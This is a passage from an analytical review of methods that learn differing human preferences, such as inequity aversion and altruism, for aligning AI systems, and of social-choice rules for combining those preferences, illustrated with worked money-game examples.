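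penalty strength × ln(probability of the answer now / its starting probability)

DPO adjusts the probabilities until these implied rewards predict the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry model. EM-DPO does this for several types at once:

1. **Start.** Make K copies of the starting model, one per type, and sort the annotators into rough groups with a standard clustering algorithm, so that the copies begin to differ.
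2. **Membership weights.** Update each annotator's membership weights (the probabilities of belonging to each type) and the types' shares, as in the ordinary EM algorithm. Each type's language model supplies the probabilities of the annotator's choices.
3. **Weighted updates.** Train each copy on everyone's choices, counting each choice in proportion to the annotator's membership weight for that type.
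4. **Repeat.** Go back to step 2. The experiments used five rounds.

Suppose two types are equally common and the penalty strength is 0.1, as in the experiments. An annotator picks answer A over answer B. Training has multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by 20 in the first type's model and divided it by 20 in the second's. The implied rewards of A and B differ by 0.1 × ln(20), or 0.3, so the probability of this choice is 0.57 under the first model and 0.43 under the second. One such choice moves the annotator's membership weight for the first type from 0.5 to 0.57, and ten move it to 0.95. The algorithm therefore works best when the data link many choices to each annotator.

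**Simulated countries.** Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. They drew each person's answers to 32 survey questions at random from real poll results for that person's country. The table shows how often each method predicted which of two answers a simulated person preferred.

| Country | Single model | EM-DPO | One model per country, countries known |
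|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Average | 73.0% | 73.5% | 74.0% |

EM-DPO gained half a percentage point over the single model. Knowing everyone's country gained only one point, so this test could show only a small benefit from types. If each figure is based on the 256 evaluation examples the paper lists, its standard error is nearly 3 points, and none of these averages clearly differ.

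EM-DPO did better on the reward margin, the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. Its margins were 29% to 39% larger than the single model's, and also larger than those of the models trained on known countries. More confident models are a more likely explanation than the one Chidambaram and colleagues suggest, which is that the algorithm may have found structure within countries. The simulated people from one country all drew their answers from the same poll, so there were no lasting differences between them for the algorithm to find.

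**Simulated personalities.** The second test compared two-option and three-option choices from three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. When each personality's accuracy is weighted by its share, the single model and two-option EM-DPO both predicted 58.0% of choices, while three-option EM-DPO predicted 60.4%. The paper describes the three-option version as best on both accuracy and margin, but for the personality without an opposite, the single model was more accurate than three-option EM-DPO, at 66.6% against 63.4%.

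In both tests, the team scored each group with the learned model that suited it best. This shows that the K models include a suitable one, but not that the algorithm would assign the right model to a given person. The team chose K by looking for the point where margins stopped improving, which gave four types in both tests, although the second population had three.

### Mixtures that depend on the prompt

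With anonymous data, EM-DPO would have to treat every comparison as coming from a different person. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead let the mixture depend on the prompt. They keep an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model fixed and add several small output layers, each of which is a separate reward function. A second network, the router, assigns each reward function a weight based on the prompt. The probability of a choice is the weighted average of its probabilities under the separate functions.

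The second stage uses context, such as an instruction stating what the user cares about. For each of 50 comparisons per criterion, the algorithm multiplies each reward function's weight by exp(−loss / temperature), where the loss is the negative log of the probability the function gave to the recorded choice. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and trains the router to predict them from the prompt and context. At a temperature of 1, this is Bayes' rule, as in EM-DPO's membership weights, except that the weights belong to prompts and contexts rather than to people.

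A single Bradley-Terry model cannot remove the error caused by disagreement between groups, as Shen and colleagues also prove. A mixture cannot remove it either without some information about which group a choice came from. In the 50/50 population with alphas of 0.5 and −0.5, the best prediction for (6, 12) against (6, 6) has an average loss of 0.69 when the chooser's type is unknown. Knowing the type would reduce the loss to 0.19.

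The tests used HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of answers on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and RPR, which includes a criterion for each comparison, such as humour or scientific rigour. Preference-700K, a much larger collection of ordinary comparisons, served only as training data.

| Training data | Test data | Single reward model | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% |
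| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 81.0% |

The 16-point gain on RPR is mostly due to a weak baseline. The training set had only 5,800 comparisons, and Shen and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all criteria agreed, so the single model learned from labels that often contradicted each other. A single model trained on preference-700K reached 80% on the same test, and MiCRo added one point to that.

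The router did not make the best use of the learned reward functions. It reached 82% accuracy on RPR, while picking the best function for each criterion in hindsight gave 92% and fitting weights to 16 labelled test examples per criterion gave 90%. A few of a user's own answers may therefore be more useful than a description of what the user wants.

MiCRo recovers a set of criteria for judging text. An inequity-averse person and a surplus maximiser who type the same prompt get the same weights, unless the context states how they feel about other people's outcomes. The same limitation applies to *PrefMoE*, in which Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture of four reward functions on crowdworkers' comparisons of robot movements. The crowdworkers disagreed with one another, and the mixture gave the best average performance in each of the three sets of tasks. But its router uses information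 about the movement and not about who judged it, so it learns nothing about types of people.

### A personal mix of shared components

A low-rank reward model keeps track of individuals but shares most of what it learns. It has a few component reward functions, common to everyone, and gives each person a weight on each component:

person's reward = w₁ × component 1 + w₂ × component 2 + …

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a version called LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025. LoRe learns the components and each annotator's weights together by maximising the likelihood of comparisons labelled with annotators' identities. The components then stay fixed, and LoRe learns only a handful of weights for each new person.

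The two-weight utility function has this form already, with three components:

U = own payoff + alpha × (amount behind) − beta × (amount ahead)

Each person's weights on the components are lambda, lambda × alpha and −lambda × beta. Any types would show up as clusters of people with similar weights, but the model doesn't require types to exist.

The components are not types. If the weights can take any value, replacing two components with their sum and difference, and adjusting everyone's weights to match, leaves all predictions unchanged, so the data cannot determine which pair is right. LoRe requires each person's weights to be positive and sum to one, which makes everyone a blend of the components. If the components were a surplus maximiser and an inequity-averse person with an alpha of −0.5, an even blend would have an alpha of 0.

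Freedman cites a 2025 result by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights. The precision of that estimate depends on the questions asked. Suppose someone has an alpha of 0.25 and a lambda of 1, and the analyst knows lambda. From ten independent choices between (6, 6) and (6, 12), the analyst can estimate her alpha with a standard error of about 0.14. That is precise enough to tell her apart from someone with an alpha of −0.3, but not reliably from a surplus maximiser.

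The shared components must also be able to represent a new person's preferences. If every original annotator weighed others' payoffs the same whether ahead or behind, the model might learn only two components, own payoff and other's payoff. It then couldn't represent someone with an alpha of −0.3 and a beta of 0.3, however many comparisons she answered.

Freedman's experiment is one of the few in this literature to include a concern for equality. It simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with preset weights on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The average weight on equality ranged from −1.0 for 16th-century traditionalists to 1.2 for 21st-century progressives. Weights fitted to each simulated person's comparisons correctly predicted which of two new answers that person would prefer 86% to 91% of the time.

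This experiment tests only the last step. Freedman supplied the six components and scored every answer on them by hand, so the model did not have to learn that equality matters. The experiment also does not include a comparison with a single reward model.

### Adapting to a new person from examples

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, predict a new person's choices without fitting weights for that person. They put a few example choices into the input of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and the network predicts the next choice without further training.

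They first prove that a simple version of this fails. Their one-layer transformer subtracts the rejected option's features from the chosen option's in each example, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear formula learned in training. The average grows in proportion to the person's weights when preferences are weak but levels off when they are strong, as the logistic curve does, so no single linear formula can correct for this in everyone.

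Sun and colleagues go too far in describing adaptation from choices alone as impossible. Given enough varied questions, logistic regression on the same choices would recover the person's weights, so adaptation requires a better calculation rather than more information.

They address this by adding response times. Under the drift-diffusion model, the average choice (counting one option as +1 and the other as −1) divided by the average response time is proportional to the difference in utility between the options. But a reliable average requires several people of the same type to answer the same question, so someone must already know which people share a type.

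In simulations, the transformer predicted 78% of choices by people unlike those in its training data, and 89% when it also had response times. For people like those in the training data, response times lowered accuracy from 94% to 88%.

Sun and colleagues also used real choices by 42 people between pairs of foods, where picking a pair meant receiving one of its two foods at random. For people new to the network, accuracy with 16 examples was 63% without response times and 71% with them. With four examples, it was 58% without response times and 61% with them. The network was given each participant's rating of every food, so it only had to learn how people combine those ratings, for instance whether they avoid any chance of getting a food they dislike. Sun and colleagues do not compare these results with those of a single reward model, and their method outputs predictions rather than types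 or weights.

### Inferring altruism from behaviour

Someone watching people at work, unlike an experimenter who sets the payoffs, has to infer what each person wants for herself as well as how much she cares about others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer both at once. They assume that each person maximises

own reward + altruism × average reward of the others in the group

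With two people and an altruism above −1, this is the two-weight function with alpha and beta both equal to altruism / (1 + altruism). Someone with an altruism of 1 maximises surplus, someone with 0 is selfish, and someone with −0.25 has an alpha and beta of −0.33.

A person's own preferences and her altruism are easy to confuse. Suppose a cook hands an ingredient to a colleague. She might be selfish and value handing it over 0.5 units more than keeping it. Or she might value keeping it 0.5 units more, but have an altruism of 0.5 toward a colleague who gains 2 units from getting it. Handing it over has a total advantage of 0.5 units in both cases, so she behaves identically.

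Observing the cook with a different colleague can distinguish the explanations. If the new colleague has no use for the ingredient, the selfish cook still prefers handing it over by a margin of 0.5, while the altruistic cook now prefers keeping it by the same margin. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove more generally that if the analyst observes each person in two different groups, and people behave differently enough in the two, the data determine everyone's altruism exactly and everyone's own rewards up to a constant. Observing three people in all three possible pairs can be enough.

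The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that people follow a logistic choice rule with a known sensitivity, each responding to how the others behave. The method that worked best in practice first estimates how each person behaves in each situation, then searches for rewards and altruism levels that make this behaviour close to a logistic response, without requiring an exact match.

Its first test used random three-player games, with four simulated people playing in different combinations. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as guessing, the error in altruism was 0.024, compared with 0.352 when the same amount of data came from a single group. A second method, which applies the logistic rule directly, depended much less on varied groups. Its error was 0.040 with varied groups and 0.059 with a single group.

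In the second test, three simulated chefs worked in pairs and were all selfish or slightly hostile. The error in estimated altruism was 0.008 with data from all three pairs and 0.076 with data from one. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards, and raised the partner's altruism. When the rewards were inferred from all three pairs, the partner helped the remaining chef about as much as one that knew the true rewards. When they were inferred by an older method, which used data from only one pair, raising the partner's altruism did not help the chef and sometimes did harm. An AI system meant to help someone can therefore fail to do so, or harm them, if it mistakes their hostility to a colleague for a personal taste.

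These results required a lot of data. Each simulated chef appears in about 670 recordings of 1,000 steps each, and each player in the random games appears in 150. No laboratory could collect that much data from people, though a video game company might.

Inequity aversion is a deeper problem for this approach. The model gives each person one level of altruism toward everyone, whether she is ahead of them or behind, and separates altruism from personal taste by comparing her behavior in different groups. An inequity-averse chef would help a colleague who is doing worse than she is and obstruct one who is doing better. Her concern for others would therefore change with the group, but the separation requires it to stay the same. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest letting altruism depend on what has happened so far, which might allow for such people but would add more unknowns.

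### Clustering the value systems of a society

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to estimating a few types of people. It assumes that people agree on what each value means but weight the values differently. Its algorithm learns one reward function per value, shared by the whole society, and a set of weights for each cluster of people.

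Each person answers two kinds of question about pairs of behaviours: which one she prefers overall, and which one better serves a particular value, such as safety. Answers to the second kind determine what the values mean. The algorithm then alternates between assigning each person to the cluster that best predicts her overall preferences and updating the rewards and weights. Unlike EM-DPO, it assigns each person to only one cluster. As it runs, it also generates new questions about behaviours that are best under its current estimates.

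Both tests used simulated people. In the first, 15 firefighters had five different ways of weighing professional standards against saving lives at all costs. Each started by giving 100 overall judgements and 100 about each value. Over ten runs, the algorithm usually found four clusters and sometimes five, and predicted 96.8% of people's overall preferences on test data. An earlier version, which asked no new questions, predicted 91.5% with two clusters. The new version also learned the meaning of the values better, so the extra clusters account for only part of the improvement.

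The second test involved 28 drivers with 14 different ways of weighing speed of arrival, pedestrians' safety and comfort. The algorithm could use up to 15 clusters but found only four to six, and it still predicted 90.8% of preferences.

Merging similar drivers is sensible if the aim is a short list of policies, and the algorithm's objective favors it by rewarding clusters that differ from one another. But someone who assumed that each cluster was one kind of driver would conclude that this society has about five kinds, when it has 14.

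The trade-off between a driver's own arrival time and pedestrians' safety resembles a trade-off between oneself and others. However, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require every weight to be positive, so their model cannot represent a driver who wants to harm a pedestrian. It could represent a selfish person or an altruist, but not inequity aversion, because nothing in it depends on who is better off.

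### How far this evidence applies to concern for others

The next table compares the methods. A gain means percentage points of accuracy over a single reward model or a single language model.

| Method | Data per person | What it recovers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO (Chidambaram and colleagues) | 32 choices, or one | A language model per type | 0.5 with 32 choices; 0 to 2.4 with one |
| MiCRo (Shen and colleagues) | None linked to a person; 50 labelled comparisons per criterion | Criteria for judging text | 1 to 16 |
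| Low-rank model (Freedman) | About 10 choices for a new person | Weights on shared components | Not compared |
| In-context adaptation (Sun and colleagues) | 4 to 16 choices | Predictions only | Not compared |
| Altruism inference (Villin and Dimitrakakis) | 150,000 or more recorded steps | Own rewards and altruism | Not compared |
| Value clustering (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues) | 300 to 400 judgements, plus later questions | Shared values and clusters of weights | Not compared |

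None of these papers tests its method on people with separately measured inequity aversion or surplus maximisation. Most of the people are simulated, and the real ones differ in how they judge text, robot movements or food gambles. The experiments show that the algorithms can run at the scale of modern AI and sometimes find groups researchers built into the data, but are weak evidence that they would find the inequity-averse, altruistic and selfish groups that appear in money games.

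Social preferences also pose a difficulty that differences of style do not, because "own payoff" means something different for each person. Suppose Ana and Ben judge two plans for sharing a bonus. The first gives Ana 6 and Ben 12, and the second gives them 8 each. If both are selfish and lambda is 1, Ana picks the second plan 88% of the time and Ben picks the first 98% of the time. A mixture model given only the text of the plans will put them in opposite types, although their alphas and betas are identical. To recover social preferences, a reward model needs data on what each plan gives the person judging it. Annotators who judge plans for strangers have no payoff of their own, so their answers may show their views on fairness but not what they would give up for it.

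Accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a method has found the right types. A single utility function predicts about as well as the correct types on questions that everyone answers the same way. Low accuracy does not necessarily mean the types are wrong, either. A surplus maximiser with a lambda of 1 picks (6, 7) over (6, 6) only 62% of the time, so even a model with her exact preferences could reach at most 62% accuracy on that question.

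A direct test seems feasible. A few hundred annotators could take Kerschbamer's test with real money, then compare AI answers that propose ways to divide something between the annotator and others. The analyst would fit types to these comparisons alone and check them against the types from the money test. Assigning everyone to the largest type would be right for about half of the general Swiss population, so the fitted types would have to match the money test clearly more often than that. They would also have to predict new comparisons better than a single reward model does. If they predicted better but did not match the money test, a developer could still use them to choose answers, but should not call them altruists or egalitarians.

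## Using the recovered types to decide what an AI system should do

Even perfect estimates of people's preferences don't determine whose preferences an AI system should follow when they conflict. Suppose a developer knows for certain that a population is 70% surplus maximisers with an alpha of 0.5 and 30% inequity-averse people with an alpha of −0.5, and an AI system must choose one outcome for all of them. Each person will get 6, and her partner, a stranger, will get 6, 9 or 12. Surplus maximisers value (6, 6), (6, 9) and (6, 12) at 6, 7.5 and 9, while inequity-averse people value them at 6, 4.5 and 3, so the two types rank the outcomes in opposite orders.

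*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that the loss function in training acts as an implicit rule for combining preferences, so a developer who never chooses a rule still applies one. An ordinary reward model comes close to Borda count. Many developers first replace annotators' split votes on each pair with the majority's answer. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. If everyone in the 65/35 population always chose the option they preferred, (6, 6) would win, because the 65% with an alpha of −0.2 would outvote the 35% with an alpha of 0.5. But with a lambda of 1, the larger type's preferences are weaker, so its choices follow them less reliably. Each of (6, 6), (6, 8) and (6, 12) then wins one contest, with 51% or 52% of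 the choices, so the three tie.

### Four rules, two populations

The table applies four explicit rules to the choice among (6, 6), (6, 9) and (6, 12) in both populations, assuming that everyone votes for the outcome she prefers. A type's regret is the utility it loses compared with its favourite outcome.

| Rule | 70/30 population | 65/35 population | What the rule compares between people |
|---|---|---|---|
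| Highest average utility | (6, 12) | (6, 12) | Gains and losses |
| Majority vote | (6, 12) | (6, 6) | Nothing |
| Smallest maximum regret | (6, 9) | (6, 12) | Gains and losses |
| Personalisation | (6, 12) for 70%, (6, 6) for 30% | (6, 12) for 35%, (6, 6) for 65% | Nothing |

In the 70/30 population, average utility is 7.2 for (6, 12), 6.6 for (6, 9) and 6 for (6, 6). But compared with the option they each prefer, inequity-averse people lose 3 under (6, 12) and surplus maximisers lose 3 under (6, 6). Under (6, 9), each type loses only 1.5.

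Minimising the largest regret doesn't always produce a compromise. In the 65/35 population, the majority loses 1.2 under (6, 12), while surplus maximisers would lose 1.5 under (6, 9), so the rule chooses the outcome preferred by the minority, whose preference is stronger. The rule also ignores how large each type is. With the types in the 70/30 population, it would choose (6, 9) even if only 1% of people were inequity-averse, so a false type made up of careless clickers would get as much weight as a real one. The rule's choice can also depend on outcomes it doesn't choose. If (6, 18) were also available to the 70/30 population, surplus maximisers would lose 4.5 under (6, 9), and the rule would switch to (6, 12), where each type loses 3.

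Personalisation leaves nobody in either population with regret, but it works only when different people can have different outcomes, as with a chatbot's advice but not a city's tax laws. Personalisation also gives some strangers 6 instead of 12 because of their partners' preferences.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Majority voting requires only each person's ranking of the options. The average and the largest regret also depend on how one person's gain compares with another's loss, and we can't infer that comparison from choices.

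The two-weight function sets the scale by making each person's weights sum to one. Measuring utility by willingness to pay is just as natural, and everyone makes the same choices on both scales. A surplus maximiser would pay up to 6 to get (6, 12) instead of (6, 6), and an inequity-averse person would pay up to 2 to prevent it. On this scale, surplus maximisers have a regret of 3 under (6, 9), while inequity-averse people have a regret of only 2 under (6, 12), so minimising the largest regret now selects (6, 12) for the 70/30 population. The option with the highest average utility can change too. If 40% were surplus maximisers and 60% inequity-averse, the original scale would favour (6, 6) and willingness to pay would favour (6, 12).

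The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of averaging. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he asks which society a person would choose if she had an equal chance of occupying each position in it. He answers that a rational person would pick the one with the highest average utility. He also derives the rule from axioms. If individuals' preferences and moral preferences are both rational, and an alternative is morally better whenever somebody prefers it and nobody opposes it, then moral preferences must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. Treating people symmetrically makes the weights equal.

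Giving people's utilities equal weight still requires a common scale. Harsanyi says that we compare utilities by imagining ourselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and assuming that people are otherwise psychologically alike. He concedes that nobody can test this assumption directly, but argues that we already rely on it when we believe that other people have feelings. That seems a good reason to think comparisons are possible, but it doesn't settle which of the two scales a developer should use.

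Some developers may prefer to protect whoever is worst off by choosing the outcome with the highest minimum utility. That outcome is (6, 6), where nobody's utility falls below 6. This rule requires comparing people's levels of utility as well as their gains and losses. Under it, an inequity-averse person with (6, 12) counts as worse off than a surplus maximiser with (6, 12), although both have 6 dollars. Harsanyi rejects the rule as irrational because it depends only on the worst possibility, however unlikely.

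A limit on harm is less extreme. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that when utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, a single list of numbers can summarise how a model affects everyone's welfare. Maximising average utility while capping any person's or group's loss then becomes a standard linear problem. If no type in the 70/30 population may lose more than 2 compared with (6, 6), one solution is to choose (6, 12) two-thirds of the time and (6, 6) otherwise, which gives an average utility of 6.8.

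People may also lie about their preferences. If the inequity-averse 30% convinced the developer that their alpha was −1.2, the average alpha would fall just below zero and the system would choose (6, 6). Exaggerating costs money in a dictator game, but annotators lose nothing by exaggerating when they compare chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, removes the incentive to lie. Holding a separate vote on each decision also removes it. But for the 70/30 population, a random dictatorship gives an average utility of 6.84, which is 0.36 less than always choosing (6, 12).

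### Minimising the largest regret in a language model

Chidambaram and colleagues use regret to combine the language models that EM-DPO trains for each type. The result is a single model for users whose type is unknown. The method works as follows:

1. Give every type the same weight.
2. Give each annotator a weight by multiplying each type's weight by her probability of belonging to it and adding up the results.
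3. Train the shared model briefly on everyone's choices, using these weights.
4. Calculate each type's regret, which is the reward from its own model's answers minus the reward from the shared model's answers.
5. Increase the weights of types with large regrets, then return to step 2.

If the shared model moves towards (6, 12), the weight on the inequity-averse annotators increases and moves it back. The model need not settle on (6, 9), because giving (6, 6) half the time and (6, 12) the other half also results in an expected regret of 1.5 for each type.

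On simulated people from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for one model trained on everybody and 3.54 for an even mix of the type models. On the simulated personalities, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14 for the single model and 6.26 for the even mix. Chidambaram and colleagues say regret was almost halved, but relative to the single model, that is true only of the country data. The improvement for the worst-served personality group also came partly from making another group worse off, raising its regret from 1.46 to 1.74.

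In the country test, three types had no regret and the fourth had a regret of 1.73. If the types' interests conflict, an exact solution would normally give the first three some regret to reduce the fourth's, so the procedure may not have found it. Chidambaram and colleagues call the procedure a lightweight approximation. The exact version would have to generate text continuously while keeping every type's model in memory.

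The scale problem recurs here, though it is harder to see. These rewards include lambda, so a type that answers more consistently appears to have more at stake. If surplus maximisers had a lambda of 3 and inequity-averse people a lambda of 1, surplus maximisers would lose 4.5 units of reward under (6, 9) and inequity-averse people would lose 3 under (6, 12). The method would choose (6, 12), although nobody's alpha had changed. Dividing each type's rewards by its lambda would fix this in a money game, but a reward model for text has no natural unit to divide by.

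### Counting a person more than once

The calculations so far count only the people who get 6 and leave out their partners. Suppose each partner cares only about her own payoff. Moving from (6, 6) to (6, 12) then gives her 6 more units of utility. If she is paired with a surplus maximiser, the pair gains 9, and if she is paired with an inequity-averse person, it gains 3. Total utility is therefore higher under (6, 12) whatever the mix of types.

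A $6 payoff to the same kind of person adds 9 to total utility in one pair and 3 in the other. Popularity can also decide who gets help. Suppose an AI system can give $10 to Ben or $12 to Cal, who each care only about their own money. Three onlookers each put a weight of 0.1 on Ben's payoff and none on Cal's. Helping Ben adds 10 + 3 × 0.1 × 10 = 13 to total utility and helping Cal adds 12, so a system that maximizes total utility would help Ben because the onlookers care about him.

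In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting external preferences. A personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. As the Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's entry *Preference* summarises his argument, equal respect requires counting everyone's personal preferences, but including external preferences counts some people twice. My wish to be rich should count, and so should yours, but my wish that you be poor should not.

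Alpha and beta measure external preferences, so a developer who followed Dworkin's advice would leave them out and add up the remaining preferences. If a dollar counts the same for everyone, the system would then always choose the largest total payoff, as a surplus maximiser would. It would choose (0, 13) over (6, 6), even for an entirely inequity-averse population. The developer would still need to estimate the types, because they can't remove people's concern for others from the recorded choices without knowing how large it is.

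A good reply to the charge of double counting is that everyone's weights sum to one in the two-weight function, so a surplus maximiser who puts half her weight on a stranger has only half left for herself. She has as much influence as anyone else and has chosen to use some of it for another person. Cal can therefore complain that Ben's popularity is unfair if equality means giving each person's life the same weight, but not if it means giving each person's preferences the same weight.

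According to the dictionary, critics also doubt that anyone can clearly separate the two kinds of preference. Someone who doesn't want to earn less than her colleague has a preference about both her own position and her colleague's pay.

### Excluding only hostile preferences

Harsanyi would exclude much less. He wants to leave out "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" and keep benevolent preferences. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill towards people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help her hurt another. Someone with hostile preferences remains a member of the moral community, but those preferences don't count.

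A developer could put this into practice by replacing every negative alpha or beta with zero. For the 70/30 population, again counting only the people who get 6, the change raises the advantage of (6, 12) over (6, 6) in average utility from 1.2 to 2.1. If the shares were reversed, the change would alter the decision, because the average of actual preferences would favour (6, 6) by 1.2 and the edited average would favour (6, 12) by 0.9. Positive weights would stay the same, so Ben would still beat Cal.

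Harsanyi's proposal to exclude hostile preferences is hard to reconcile with another of his principles, that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for her. He applies that test to the preferences people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly, rather than to their actual ones. But such people can still have hostile preferences, and he excludes those too. He cites the philosopher J. J. C. Smart as holding the opposite view, and admits that he knows of no clear formal criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones.

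Another objection is that if a person is less happy when her neighbour gets richer, a sum that leaves out her envy measures welfare inaccurately. Harsanyi's best answer is probably that the sum is meant to guide moral decisions, not to record every feeling. But that answer depends on a moral judgement about which feelings deserve weight, which choice data cannot supply.

### Envy or a belief about fairness

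The exclusion is hard to apply to behindness aversion. Someone who pays to take money from a richer person may envy that person, or she may think nobody should have more than anyone else without a good reason. Harsanyi would ignore the envy, but a belief about fairness is closer to what he calls a moral preference. The two motives can produce identical choices in every dictator game where she has less than the other player.

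Setting negative weights to zero would keep an inequity-averse person's willingness to give to someone poorer as kindness but discard her willingness to take from someone richer as malice, even if both came from the same belief in equality. Her choices when she is ahead can help distinguish that belief from envy. The inequity-averse group in Fehr and colleagues' Swiss data equalised payoffs both when ahead and when behind, which fits a belief in equality. The behindness-averse students in Zurich had a beta close to zero, meaning they gave little weight to the other person's payoff when ahead, which looks more like envy. Neither pattern is conclusive, since a person can envy the rich and also pity the poor.

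A better test is to have her choose for two strangers. If she only dislikes having less than others, she has no reason to prefer (6, 6) to (6, 12) when neither payoff is hers. If she thinks inequality is unfair, she will still choose (6, 6). She might also choose (6, 6) because she dislikes seeing anyone do well, so the strangers should sometimes have earned their unequal payoffs.

### Choosing with one's own money and choosing for others

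Economists call someone who divides money between other people an impartial spectator, and someone who divides it between herself and another person a stakeholder. In a typical spectator experiment, two workers do a task, performance or luck determines what they earn, and the spectator decides whether to redistribute their earnings. Her own pay doesn't depend on her choice, so the choice is evidence of what she considers fair.

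Spectators and stakeholders choose differently, and not only because stakeholders are selfish. In *Equity versus Equality*, Konow, Saijo and Akai (2020) had participants do a real task before the money was divided. Spectators favoured shares in proportion to each person's contribution. Stakeholders with an anonymous partner chose a division between proportional and equal, and those who had met and talked with their partner divided the money even more equally. A developer who took the stakeholders' choices as people's view of a fair rule for strangers would therefore overestimate support for equal shares.

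The two-weight function also leaves out who earned what. A spectator who believes in proportional pay will choose (6, 12) over (9, 9) if the second worker did twice as much, and (9, 9) if both did the same amount. An analyst who recorded only the payoffs would think her preferences had changed. The difficulty of each person's work can matter too. In *Difficult Merits*, Drucker (2025) gave some workers a harder task than others, and a significant share of participants, both as spectators and as stakeholders, compensated the workers who had the harder task.

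Spectators' judgements are the better guide to how an AI system should divide things when it acts for many people, such as when it drafts a company's bonus policy. They avoid the double counting problem because the developer treats them as opinions about the rule, not as benefits to the people who hold them. Stakeholders' choices suit an assistant that negotiates for one person. They also help predict how people will respond to a rule once it affects their own money.

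A developer who uses spectators' judgements still has to combine preferences. Spectators who see the same facts disagree, although Harsanyi expected people's moral preferences to agree once they agreed on the facts. Some leave earnings as they are, others equalise them, and others equalise only what luck determined. The developer therefore needs a mixture model for these types as well, and then a rule for choosing among them. A spectator also gives up nothing by making a judgement, so she may endorse a rule that she would not cooperate with as a participant.

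### Democratic AI

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind project in which an AI system designed a rule for dividing money and the people subject to the rule voted on it. Participants played a game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. Players could keep their coins or put them into a fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

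The team trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, without estimating anyone's utility function. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, tested it on new people, and used the results to improve the simulation.

Each new group played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again. The AI's rule won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against shares in proportion to the number of coins each player contributed, and 55% against shares in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player contributed. It resembled this last rule, but returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. It also won 62% of votes against people whom the team had trained and paid to divide the fund in ways that players would vote for.

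These totals don't show that richer and poorer players disagreed. When players started with unequal amounts, about 77% of the poorer players preferred the AI's rule to shares in proportion to coins contributed, but only about 22% of the richer ones did. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less serious here because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in most societies. If the disadvantaged were a minority, the same method would serve them badly.

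The majority's self-interest set some limits. The team trained another rule on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule gave most of the fund to the poorer players, so the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off. Overall, 57% of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour.

Everyone who voted was a stakeholder, so the votes mix views about fairness with self-interest. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022), a published reply, objects to the word "democratic" and calls the method experimental economics combined with machine learning. In a later review, *Deep mechanism design* (2025), Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, including members of the original team, make the related point that learning from votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They suggest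 better voting rules and choosing representatives by lot (sortition) as partial remedies. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies sortition to training AI systems on human feedback.

The review also describes a successor called HCMD-zero, which doesn't need researchers to supply rival rules. It starts with a random rule, has people vote between two games played under it, trains a new rule on imitations of those people, and repeats. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong human-designed alternatives.

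In another follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), an AI planner aimed to maximise players' total earnings instead of votes. It lent resources from a common pool to four players, who decided how much to return. Players earned about 150% more under the planner than under a rule that allocated resources in proportion to what each had last returned, and inequality was lower. The team then wrote a simple imitation of the planner, which shared resources almost equally when the pool was nearly full and otherwise rewarded those who had returned the most.

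A retrained planner earned players more than the simple rule did, but distributed the earnings less equally. Players preferred to play again under the simple rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand. Some of that preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the planner's goal. Still, players chose the simple rule over a planner that aimed to maximize total payoff, which is the objective that remains after removing all external preferences.
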